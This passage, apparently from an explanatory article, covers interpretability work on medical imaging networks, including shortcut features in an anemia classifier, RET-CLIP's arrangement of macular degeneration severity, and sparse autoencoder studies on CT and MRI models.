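Adding eyeliner to photographs of the outside of the eye raised a classifier's predicted probability of low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia. The same edit raised the predicted probability that the person was female, and anemia is common among women of reproductive age. The classifier had apparently learned to use signs of a person's sex as well as visible signs of low hemoglobin.

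The experts could not describe every discovered change. A generator can find a setting that reliably changes the output but matches nothing doctors have a term for. A list of named lesions would miss these settings even if it included every known retinal sign.

### How one network arranges macular degeneration

Researchers can also search the activations of an existing network. In *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models*, Fineschi, Panic and colleagues (2026) studied RET-CLIP, a network trained on retinal photographs paired with clinical reports. They took 3,931 pairs of photographs, one of each eye, from 448 patients in a long-running study of age-related macular degeneration. RET-CLIP turned each pair into a list of 1,024 activations. Each patient had a severity score from 0 to 5.

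The scores overlapped along a gradient from healthy to advanced disease rather than forming six separate groups. The distance between group averages, measured by the angle between them, was 0.005 for scores 0 and 1 but 0.127 for scores 0 and 5.

Classifiers trained on these activations had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 for detecting any macular degeneration, 0.814 for detecting late disease and 0.446 for distinguishing all six scores. Chance accuracy is lower with six scores than with two classes, but the decline remains on a scale where chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, with values of 69%, 63% and 34%. One classifier recognized 91% of healthy cases and more than 75% of those with scores 4 and 5, but fewer than 15% of those with each of the scores in between.

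Fineschi and colleagues then selected the activations that most influenced the classifiers and compared them with the patients' recorded signs. Most of these activations tracked drusen size and pigment changes. One tracked late damage, including atrophy (patches where the retina has wasted away) and new blood vessels. The classifiers therefore rely at least partly on familiar lesions.

Overall severity could produce these correlations, so comparing patients with the same severity score would be a stricter test. Oddly, most of the influential activations came from the right eye, and the researchers found no explanation. If both eyes provide similar information, the classifiers may have relied more on one for largely arbitrary reasons. A ranking of activations would then be a poor guide to which signs matter most.

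### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x in terms of a much larger set of features z, almost all of which are zero for any one image. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a common version:

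z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The table of weights W_enc computes a value for every feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. A second table, W_dec, rebuilds the activations from the remaining features, and b is a list of constants. Training makes the copy x̂ as close as possible to x. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, much like a concept activation vector, but here researchers obtain the direction first and then name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

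The medical results cited so far for this method come from body scans, not retinal photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two networks, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. For one of them, DINOv3, the selected version converted 1,024 activations into 8,192 features, with about 40 active per image.

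For BiomedParse, classifiers that recognize body parts from only ten features kept 87.8% of the performance they had with all the network's activations. That percentage appears to compare raw AUCs. If so, the AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80, and the classifiers kept about 73% of their above-chance performance. The corresponding share for DINOv3 is 61%.

Wesp and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features each from DINOv3 and BiomedParse, then had a second copy of the model pick the right description from five. The second copy picked correctly for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, where chance would give 20. But the dataset excluded images with disease, so the features describe organs, scan types and viewing angles. The study provides no evidence that the method can isolate something as small as a microaneurysm.

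It does include a valuable control, a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. An autoencoder could reconstruct up to 92% of the variation in this untrained network's activations, but the features it learned were of little use for recognizing body parts. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the features are meaningful.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) included images with disease. They extracted 4,285 features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results and tested each against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 397 features predicted at least one disease. Of the 4,463 associations they found, 69% replicated in other patients from the first site and 74% replicated at a second site.

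Nearly half of the predictive image features did not appear consistently in the radiologists' written reports. Some of the features represented tubes, drains and the aftermath of surgery, which, like laser scars in the retina, mark patients who have already had treatment. Retinal photographs could also contain predictive signs that no grading form records. But a feature's association with later disease doesn't show that a particular network uses it for a given output.

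*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to recover known body parts from ecological photographs without any labels for those parts. It presents this as a test of the tool and leaves new discoveries to later work with experts.

A retinal version could start with the local activations of a five-grade network, since a summary of the whole photograph may lose the smallest lesions. Researchers could match the resulting features to ophthalmologists' outlines, then switch off every feature that matches no known lesion and measure how much grading accuracy falls. If it barely changed, the named lesions would be nearly sufficient for that network. If it dropped sharply, researchers could examine the images that most activate the unmatched features to look for what the named lesions leave out.
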